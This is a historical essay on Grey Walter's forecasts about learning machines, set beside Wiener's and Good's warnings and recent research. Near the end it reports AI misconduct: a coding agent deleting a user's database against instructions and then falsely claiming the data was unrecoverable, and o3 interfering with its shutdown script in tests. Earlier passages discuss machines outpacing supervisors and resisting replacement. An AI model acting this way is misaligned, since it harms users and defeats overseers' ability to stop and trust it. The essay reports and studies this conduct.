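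Walter had himself given the myth-makers material in 1949, when he told the Bristol Rotarians about a brain that would forecast the future of nations. In the essay he conceded that the early claims for cybernetics "were certainly over-dramatised", without saying who had made them.

Walter's remark about dragons was a complaint that people were reporting machines that didn't exist in 1963, not mockery of people who were afraid of machines. He still expected much better machines later. He pointed out that computers had far fewer elements than the brain but worked far faster, with pulses less than a thousandth as long as a nerve impulse. A calculation that took a human prodigy several minutes took a computer a thousandth of a second.

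He also described "bionics", whose followers hoped to borrow ideas from living things to build artificial systems that performed even better. He thought that if scientists knew more about how people learn to recognise patterns, they could more easily build machines to do the same. Such machines could work in places like outer space, where men would be uncomfortable "or more concerned with other problems". In 1953 he had recommended delegating reasoning to machines, and here he extended the idea to perception.

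### Machines with characters

Walter expected learning machines to differ from one another in "temperament, disposition, character and personality". Even very simple ones built to a close specification differed a good deal, and experience made the differences larger. He contrasted them with cars, whose manufacturers treat individual differences as faults and use quality control to reduce them. Cars develop characters anyway, and these become more marked with wear, which he called the equivalent of experience in a passive machine.

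Grey Walter didn't explain how experience widens the differences, but a made-up case shows one way it could happen. Two machines with circuits like CORA are built at the same bench. Because of small variations in their parts, one connects a whistle with a light after ten coincidences and the other after twelve. Each goes to a house where the two signals coincide eleven times before the trace fades. The first machine learns to approach when it hears the whistle, so it reaches more lights, and the extra practice strengthens the association. The second goes on ignoring whistles, although it was almost identical to the first when it was built.

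This makes learning machines harder to supervise. A manufacturer who tests one new car learns a lot about the others in the batch, but testing one learning machine reveals much less about an identical model that has spent a year in a different house. Looking inside may not help much either. Walter regarded logical reasoning as a special case of statistical learning, in which confidence in the data and the rules is extremely high. He thought an observer could not identify the separate processes behind a piece of reasoning without already knowing something about the mechanism.

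He also reported surprises from groups of machines. When he confined several tortoises to a small space, they collided so often that they stopped responding to light, and he described the population as "inaccessible and aggressive". The tortoises were still working properly, but touch overrides light in each of them, and in a crowd they kept running into obstacles.

A modern safety engineer would probably classify all this as hazardous. Walter called the individuality of machines an interesting corollary and suggested that experiments on them could guide the study of human learning. He wrote that the overcrowded tortoises illustrated the value of precise definition and material imitation.

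### Willing slaves and hidden persuaders

Walter's summary of *The Human Use of Human Beings* in the essay is brief and rather one-sided. He wrote that Wiener hoped it was not too late for humanity to find in machines the willing slaves it needed for "prosperous and cultivated leisure". But Wiener had written about mechanical slaves largely as a threat to people who would have to compete with them. The hope sounds more like the one Walter himself had expressed in 1953.

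He then called it "a very faint hope indeed". The reason he gave was that the annihilation of a hundred million innocent bystanders had become "a calculated risk", not that the slaves might stop being willing. The Cuban missile crisis had ended four months before the essay appeared. In this passage, even if the machines stayed obedient, governments would kill the people who were supposed to enjoy the leisure. He was worried about misuse, as he had been in the Rotary talk of 1949, but the weapons he had in mind in 1963 already existed and didn't need to think.

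Walter called only subliminal influence sinister, in which an advertiser or politician shows people a message too faintly or briefly for them to notice. He used his own research to explain how it could work. When he repeated an unchanged stimulus, the response in large areas of the brain shrank until, after perhaps fifty repetitions, he could no longer detect it. A small change brought the response back, even one that made the stimulus weaker. He concluded that these areas respond to novelty rather than strength, so a faint but unexpected signal could affect someone who was unaware of it.

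Walter probably overrated the danger. James Vicary, the market researcher who started the scare by claiming that hidden messages sold popcorn and Coca-Cola in a cinema, had admitted in 1962 that the idea was a gimmick. Still, the passage shows that Walter was alarmed by a kind of control in which one group of people secretly influences another, using equipment that does what its operators want.

### The question and its context

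Towards the end of the essay, Walter predicted that professional "steersmen" would replace the amateurs of cybernetics. The great technical institutes of many countries were then training these professionals, and he expected them to bring more revolutionary principles and devices to "technocratic culture". He expected one of the most significant struggles to be over "the cybernetics of cybernetics in society", and asked "who is to control whom and with what purpose?"

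The question seems to be about who controls human experts, though on its own it could easily be about machines and their makers. Walter had just been writing about a new class of such experts, and the next paragraph is about elections. "The cybernetics of cybernetics" most naturally means control over the people who know how to control things. He had also reminded readers at the start of the essay that the French physicist Ampère used the word "cybernétique" for the science of government long before Wiener borrowed it from the Greek.

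The rest of the issue supports this reading. *Anarchy* printed the essay in a set on technology, science and anarchism. In the first article, the computer programmer Harry Baecker told anarchists that a technical society cannot exist unless somebody issues directives and enforces them. If necessary, he wrote, someone who wanders on to an airfield must be shot dead before they can endanger an airliner. In the second, Maurice Goldman, a pharmacist and novelist, attacked science for its domination of nature and called the atomic bomb its "own frankenstein". Between the two, the editor placed a passage by Jacob Bronowski, who warned that a society which leaves its decisions to a few scientists armed with special magic will be a slave society. All three were concerned with what people do with scientific power, and an anarchist reader who had just read them would have taken Walter's question to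 be about that too.

Walter answered the question of who is to control whom by treating political systems as feedback devices. He described a Western election as a "binary opinion amplifier", because each constituency sends one winner to the assembly, however strong the support for the losers. The assembly's laws affect the voters, who then choose the next assembly. He thought the overall feedback was slightly positive and made party majorities swing slowly back and forth. In his view, the American system of electing a president every four years and a third of the Senate every two makes violent swings less likely.

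A dictator has no elections to inform him, so he has to rely on spies. Walter thought that such a system could be stable as long as the political police only sampled opinion. If they arrested and executed people for expressing it, they would destroy the ruler's sources of information and cause an "explosive evolution". He compared sampling opinion with the way the brain works. A new stimulus excites no more than one per cent of the available cells, but their activity clearly indicates what the person is likely to do next. He concluded that a dictator should make sure his henchmen listen for "dreams and whispers". This advice is strange for an anarchist magazine because it would help a tyrant stay in power longer.

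In these paragraphs Walter asked about the purpose of parliaments and the police. He did not discuss machines, either as rulers or as tools of government. But he thought it legitimate to ask about the purpose of any system with feedback, so he could have asked the same question about a machine that governed.

### No boss in the brain

Walter ended the essay by comparing society with the brain. "We find no boss in the brain", he wrote, and "no oligarchic ganglion or glandular Big Brother". He meant that no single part commands all the others. Different regions specialise but communicate freely. Signals from the senses spread to nearly all parts of the frontal lobes. He thought that if people must compare biological and political systems, the brain illustrates the "capacity and limitations" of an anarcho-syndicalist community.

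His account of traffic lights, earlier in the essay, helps explain how order can exist without a boss. In his system, cars operate the lights by crossing a pad in the road, so the traffic and the lights control each other. When the roads are empty, the signals keep up their own rhythm, and waves of green and red sweep through the city. Walter suspected that the brain's rhythms sort nerve impulses in much the same way, grouping them so that they reach their destinations without colliding. He also described a safety measure for when traffic jams solid, in which the lights near the centre should all turn red while the cars at the edge filter away.

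The comparison leaves out the engineer who chose the timings of the lights and the council that can change them. The parts of the brain are also less equal than Walter implied. Damage to a small area of the brain stem can end consciousness or stop a person breathing, while people have survived the loss of much larger parts of the cortex. Citizens also have interests of their own, which nerve cells don't. Letting a nerve cell die for the good of the brain doesn't wrong the cell, so a healthy brain is no evidence that a society organised the same way would be fair.

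If intelligence doesn't need a boss, an intelligent machine may not have one either, which could make it hard to control. An owner who wanted to correct its behaviour would have no central part to instruct, and might have to retrain the whole machine or switch it off. Walter considered the absence of a boss only as a strength of brains and, with reservations, of societies.

### Wiener and Good on faster and cleverer machines

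In May 1960 Wiener published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science*. He argued that a machine can surprise its makers even if they know how it works. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play draughts and could beat him after some hours of practice. Wiener accepted that people might in principle understand everything such a machine did, but he thought they might not understand it in time.

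Suppose a machine makes a thousand decisions a second and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and switch it off. By then it has made ten thousand more decisions, some of which may be irreversible. Wiener's own example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the games reward victory on points, the machine will pursue that even at the cost of the country's survival. He concluded that when people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want.

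Wiener also answered the hope for willing slaves. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, and he imagined how often a clever Greek slave in Rome must have run his master's life instead of obeying him. He thought that the more of one quality a master got, the less he could expect of the other. Walter wanted servants who were both skilled and respectful, and he did not address this argument in his passage about them.

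Walter very probably knew of this warning by 1963. In the *Anarchy* essay he discusses what Wiener said about brain rhythms in the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961). Wiener's new chapter on brain waves directly follows another new chapter, on machines that learn and reproduce, which repeats the warnings about war games and badly chosen wishes. Walter did not discuss these warnings, and when he mentioned the speed of computers, he treated it as an achievement. He may have disagreed with the warnings or thought them beside the point in an essay that was already long.

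I. J. Good, who knew Walter from the Ratio Club, went further than Wiener. He contributed an essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence to *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, Mayne and Maynard Smith, 1962), a collection of "partly-baked ideas". He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. After that he expected an "explosive" development in science, in which human scientists might have to accept a lesser role. He guessed the date would be 1978.

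Much of this depends on the step from baby to Newton requiring few extra resources, which Good asserted without much argument. Newton himself couldn't have designed a better Newton, but Good expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as nerve cells. An electronic Newton that could do a century's thinking in under an hour might get further.

Good did consider what could go wrong. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger, though it would still be selfish as it grew. He also feared that rival machines would come into conflict, and wanted a single "oracle" under the control of the United Nations. He imagined, obviously as a joke, that if America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would hold a summit conference and decide to join together, settling the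 future of world government without consulting anybody.

Good returned to the subject in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Walter had named his own learning machine *Machina docilis*, from the Latin for "easily taught". In English, "docile" has also come to mean obedient, and Good needed a machine that was both teachable and obedient.

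Good's argument depends on machines designing machines. In the *Anarchy* essay, human steersmen in technical institutes produce the new contrivances, so people set the pace. In his notes of about 1960 on the tortoise, which Holland prints, Walter mentioned reproduction only to make a pun. He wrote that some people called the tortoise a "fertile turtle" because it produced so many arguments, though it couldn't produce another turtle.

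Good also expected his connected machines to form a hierarchy, with the "brains" of ordinary robots inside the main machine, whereas Walter admired systems in which no part was in charge. A single oracle would give the United Nations only one machine to watch, but anyone who seized it would control everything. Many independent machines would be harder to seize, but also harder to supervise.

### An intelligent beetle

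Walter's last known forecast about machines is in "The Future of Machina Speculatrix", an unpublished manuscript of about 1968 in the archives of the Burden Institute. By then he was mainly studying the human brain. The later typescripts Hayward lists include a paper for a 1966 symposium in Leningrad on electrodes implanted in patients' brains, and a lecture from the same year on the history of the EEG.

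In the passage Boden quotes, Walter wrote that transistors had made a new era possible. The next creature would look more like "a small eager, active and rather intelligent beetle" than a large and clumsy tortoise. He saw no apparent limit to how small the parts could become. Designers were already thinking of circuits whose active elements would be not much larger than the brain's nerve cells, and perhaps smaller. He called this "a truly fantastic vista of exploration and high adventure".

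Walter had been much less excited about transistors eleven years earlier. In a letter of January 1957, reproduced on the web page *1957-60*, he said he had fitted a tortoise with a transistor amplifier and found no great advantage. The motors used a hundred times as much current as the valve filaments, so replacing the valves saved hardly any. In 1960 an American company, Science Materials Center, got a transistor version working and considered selling tortoises to schools. Its vice-president, Hy Ruchlis, thought the project depended on making the machine lighter so that it could use smaller motors and batteries. He also proposed running it from the mains, which would have been cheaper but would have meant that the free-ranging tortoise trailed a wire.

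A beetle would need tiny motors and a tiny battery as well as tiny circuits, and Boden's quotation doesn't include a plan for them. Shrinking helps, since a machine a tenth as long in every direction weighs only a thousandth as much. If each circuit element were a cube a fiftieth of a millimetre across, about the size of a nerve cell, a beetle with a volume of one cubic centimetre would have room for 125 million of them. Even if everything else took up nine-tenths of the space, there would be room for more than twelve million, compared with the tortoise's two. Miniature parts would also weaken Walter's practical objections of 1953 to building a full-size model of the brain.

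The words "eager", "active" and "rather intelligent" describe an animal, as did the list of attributes in *The Living Brain*, and Walter again did not mention obedience in the quoted passage. He could pick up a misbehaving tortoise and switch it off, but a machine the size of a beetle might get under the floorboards before he could reach it.

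## How historians read him and how his expectations have fared

Walter never published his forecast of a robot beetle, and it has reached readers mainly through historians of robotics. Boden quotes it near the end of her account of his machines. Holland took the title of another 2003 paper, "Exploration and high adventure", from the forecast's closing words. The forecast suits both accounts, which present Walter as an engineer decades ahead of his time.

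### A forerunner of later robotics

The best evidence for this reading is in the notes from about 1960 on the tortoise. Walter divided the machine's behaviour into four patterns: exploring, approaching moderate light, avoiding bright light, and getting round obstacles. He called some patterns "prepotent" over others, meaning they take priority. Boden considers this analysis equivalent to the "subsumption architecture" that Rodney Brooks of MIT published in 1986. In a robot with this architecture, several simple behaviours run side by side, each connecting sensors to motors, and fixed priorities decide which one moves the wheels. The robot has no central planner that draws a map and chooses a route.

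When a tortoise hits a chair leg on its way to a lamp, getting round the obstacle takes priority until the shell swings free. The tortoise then heads for the lamp again, without any part of the machine having to remember the lamp or decide to resume.

Boden writes that the tortoises were more interesting than immediately influential. The electronics of the time were too primitive to take the idea further, and for nearly thirty years most scientists dismissed the machines as toys. But they directly influenced at least one person, Brooks, who has written that he read *The Living Brain* as a boy in Adelaide and built a transistor version of the tortoise, which he called Norman.

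Holland makes the stronger claim that the tortoises were the first biologically inspired robots and the first behaviour-based ones, and in 2003 he thought they were still in many ways in the vanguard. He has also done more than any other historian to show what they couldn't do. Recharging is the clearest example. As a tortoise's batteries ran down, its amplifiers weakened, until the lamp in the hutch no longer repelled it. It was then supposed to drive in, recharge, and leave once the lamp seemed too bright again. Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked. Walter admitted in *The Living Brain* that most of the creatures, if left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch had no charger.

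This is a reason to discount Walter's descriptions of his next machine, including the beetle, because he tended to report what a design should do as if it were nearly done. It is a weaker reason to doubt his general ideas, which didn't depend on whether a particular hutch worked.

The robotics reading also covers only part of what he expected. It fits the beetle well but has little bearing on his forecast that machines would take over tedious and disputed reasoning. Neither Boden nor Holland asks in these papers whether he feared what such machines might do.

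### Delegation at work and at home

Hayward's *The Tortoise and the Love-Machine* opens with that other forecast, the passage on the servants of thought, and connects it with the way Walter ran his career. Hayward borrows the idea of delegation from the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, who argued that scientists gain influence by recruiting allies, including objects, to do part of their work. Latour's favourite example was the door-closer, which does the job of a porter. In Hayward's account, Walter's laboratory assistants, brain-wave analysers and tortoises were all allies of this sort, keeping his research going and spreading his arguments. Hayward also applies the idea to Walter's domestic life, his desires and his sense of who he was, which he thinks Callon and Latour's approach neglects.

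Other historians also supply evidence that Walter relied on collaborators. According to Holland, his wife Vivian, formerly Vivian Dovey, helped him build the first tortoises and co-wrote eight of his papers between 1944 and 1957. Former radar engineers provided much of the Burden Institute's technical skill. If Nicolas Walter was right, Grey Walter even delegated the writing of his books.

The household in *The Living Brain* looks a good deal like Walter's own working life. He was used to capable people who did what he hoped they would, which might explain why he assumed, without argument, that the servants would stay respectful. This is a guess about his psychology, and even if it is correct, he could have generalised from his own comfortable circumstances and still been right about everyone else's future. Nearly every head of a laboratory also delegates, so the pattern is less distinctive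 than it first appears.

Hayward thinks the tortoises were useful propaganda for Walter, but Boden thinks the publicity put off even some members of the Ratio Club. She also thinks that books drafted by Walter's father were never going to win Walter the respect of his colleagues. Both historians could be right, because the machines charmed the public but irritated experts. Jones cites one such expert, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who told BBC listeners in September 1949 that a real tortoise would find such a machine "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

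### Control as conversation

Andrew Pickering's reading is the most ambitious and the hardest to test. The publisher's summary of *The Cybernetic Brain* (Pickering 2010) presents British cybernetics as a model of open-ended experiment, opposed to the modern urge to dominate nature and other people. Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, defined it in 1959 as the science of exceedingly complex systems. Such systems are either too complicated to understand fully or change too fast to pin down. Pickering argues that nobody can therefore dictate what such a system does, and that people can only try something, see how the system responds, and respond in turn. The cybernetician Gordon Pask called this "conversation", and Pickering says that this is what control meant in British cybernetics.

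His modern example is the Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, completed in 1963. The dam made electricity but damaged the river below it, where sandbanks began to disappear. In 1983 the lake behind the dam nearly overflowed, so engineers released a great deal of water, and the flood unexpectedly rebuilt the sandbanks. The effect didn't last, so its managers now stage artificial floods from time to time, watch what happens downstream, and adjust the next one.

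Walter fits this picture in some ways. His tortoise found its way without a map by reacting to what it met, and in his *Anarchy* essay he admired the brain for having no boss. But a "master brain" with servants is an odd image for someone opposed to domination. The conference abstract *Tortoise because he taught us* (2018) reads the robots in the opposite way to Pickering, as putting man back at the top of a hierarchy, above animals and machines.

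Walter built the tortoises to test a hypothesis, which is a further problem for the idea that cybernetics put action before knowledge. He may have cared more about performance than most brain scientists did, but he also wanted an explanation.

The case is stronger for Beer and Pask, and one of their failures bears on Walter's servants. Around 1960 they hoped to replace a factory's managers with a pond. Pond life constantly adjusts to changes in its surroundings, and they thought it might adjust a factory too if connected to it. Pickering says the project fizzled out because it was hard to get an ecosystem "to care about the key variables of factories", which he considers a practical problem rather than one of principle. Anyone who wants respectful servants might disagree, since the pond was adaptable enough but had no stake in the factory. Conversation is a good way to learn what such a system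 does, but it doesn't guarantee that the human partner will get what they want or be able to stop.

A review in boundary 2 online points out that the British tradition had relatively little influence even within cybernetics. Few people took up the approach Pickering recommends, so the later history of computing can't show whether he is right about it.

### The novel and the dangers of automation

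None of these historians gives *Further Outlook* much attention. Boden and Holland mention it only as one of two books Walter's father may have written. The abstract and opening of Hayward's article do not mention it. The closest thing to an interpretation is the short entry in the SF Encyclopedia.

In *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*, an interview with Davenport (2021), Pickering said he found it hard to think of any cybernetician except Wiener who had warned of the dangers of automation. Walter gave more than twenty broadcasts, but of those who spoke about the new machines on the BBC in the decade after the war, Wiener was the only one Jones knew of who recognised that computers might raise social issues.

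Walter's warning to the Bristol Rotarians about a forecasting brain is a partial exception to both historians' remarks, but it doesn't refute either. Jones was writing about broadcasts, and Pickering was asked about scepticism towards technology as a cure for social problems, while Walter was warning about one kind of machine in the wrong hands.

In the same interview, Pickering recalls that the great danger of automation in Britain then seemed to be the "leisure problem". People feared that once machines had taken the jobs, the old would watch television all day and the young would turn to crime. Pask worked on the Fun Palace, a huge building with movable parts, planned for London but never built, which its designers hoped would give people something better to do. This makes Walter's 1953 forecast look less complacent. By the early 1960s, his claim that freedom from drudgery would help minds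 grow was one side of a public argument, and many people on the other side trusted the machines completely.

### Recent work

Newer writing mostly follows the robotics reading. Louise Barrett of the University of Lethbridge, in *The possible in the Life and Work of William Grey Walter* (2022), calls him the father of biologically inspired robotics and praises his "exuberant delight in exploring the bounds of the possible". She includes the novel in her references. A popular article in Nautilus (February 2026) describes the tortoises as the first autonomous robots and says they "knew their way around a room". This is misleading, because the tortoises had no map and would bump into the same obstacle repeatedly.

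Cornelius Borck, a professor at Lübeck, Phil Husbands, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence at Sussex, and Ken Barrett, a retired neuropsychiatrist, discussed Walter in a recorded event on 21 October 2025. The notice for the event, University of Lübeck's *Grey Walter* (2025), describes him as a "maverick genius of cybernetics and the EEG". Giving the EEG equal emphasis is a useful correction, since Holland counts 174 publications by Walter and says that all but a few concern the brain's electrical activity and related technical matters. The notice does not indicate what the speakers thought of his forecasts.

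*Berkeley and Heiserman as an Unexhausted Architecture for Embodied Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses Walter's work in a current debate. Its main subjects are Edmund Berkeley, an American who popularised computers as "giant brains", and David Heiserman, who wrote books on building robots at home. The paper uses Walter's tortoises, which were physical robots, to show that intelligence can appear in well-organised sensing and movement without "disembodied rationality".

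That is a fair description of the tortoises, but it is hard to reconcile with the forecast in *The Living Brain*. Walter was right that machines would do people's reasoning for them, but he built his own machines for a different purpose. The machines that now do this reasoning are mostly language models, which have no body and run on descendants of the computers Walter called parasites. They are closer to *Machina docilis* than to the calculators of 1953 in that they get their abilities from training.

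### Three expectations against the present

Walter's expectation of a beetle-sized machine has fared best. *Microscopic robots that sense, think, act, and compute* (Lassiter et al., 2025) describes swimming robots about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres in size, each with sensors, solar cells and a tiny programmable computer. More than 300,000 of them would fit into a beetle with a volume of one cubic centimetre. They can measure the temperature of the liquid around them and change their movements in response, which is roughly as much as Walter's tortoise could do. Walter was also right that circuit elements could become smaller than nerve cells, and they are now hundreds of times narrower. But "rather intelligent" is too generous for a robot that runs on less than a millionth of a watt. Power and movement have been harder to shrink than circuits, as he had reason to know from his tortoise's motors.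 Harvard's flying RoboBee, which is closer to a real insect in size, was still attached to a wire in 2025.

People have handed reasoning over to machines, but the promised mental growth is harder to find. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) used Walter's own instrument, the EEG, on 54 people writing essays. Those who used the chatbot showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. The study was small, and weaker connections are to be expected when people delegate work, so a better test is what they can do afterwards. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand Turkish school students studying mathematics. An ordinary chatbot raised their marks in practice by 48 per cent, but when it was taken away they did 17 per cent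 worse in the exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. These students hadn't yet learned the skill and came to depend on the chatbot, which seems to happen or not according to how the chatbot is told to help. Neither study looked for the play and speculation that Walter expected to fill the time saved.

Walter's assumption that the servants would stay obedient has fared worst. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then reported, falsely, that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored the data, so the agent had disobeyed him but he had not lost control. A 2025 test by the research group Palisade Research is more worrying in kind, though nobody was at risk. The researchers gave OpenAI's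 model o3 mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. In 79 of 100 runs the model interfered with the shutdown script. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. The set-up was artificial, and the model may only have learned in training to finish tasks whatever gets in the way. But Walter could cure a sulking tortoise by switching it off because the tortoise could not reach the switch, whereas an agent that can edit the files on its own computer can sometimes block its own shutdown.
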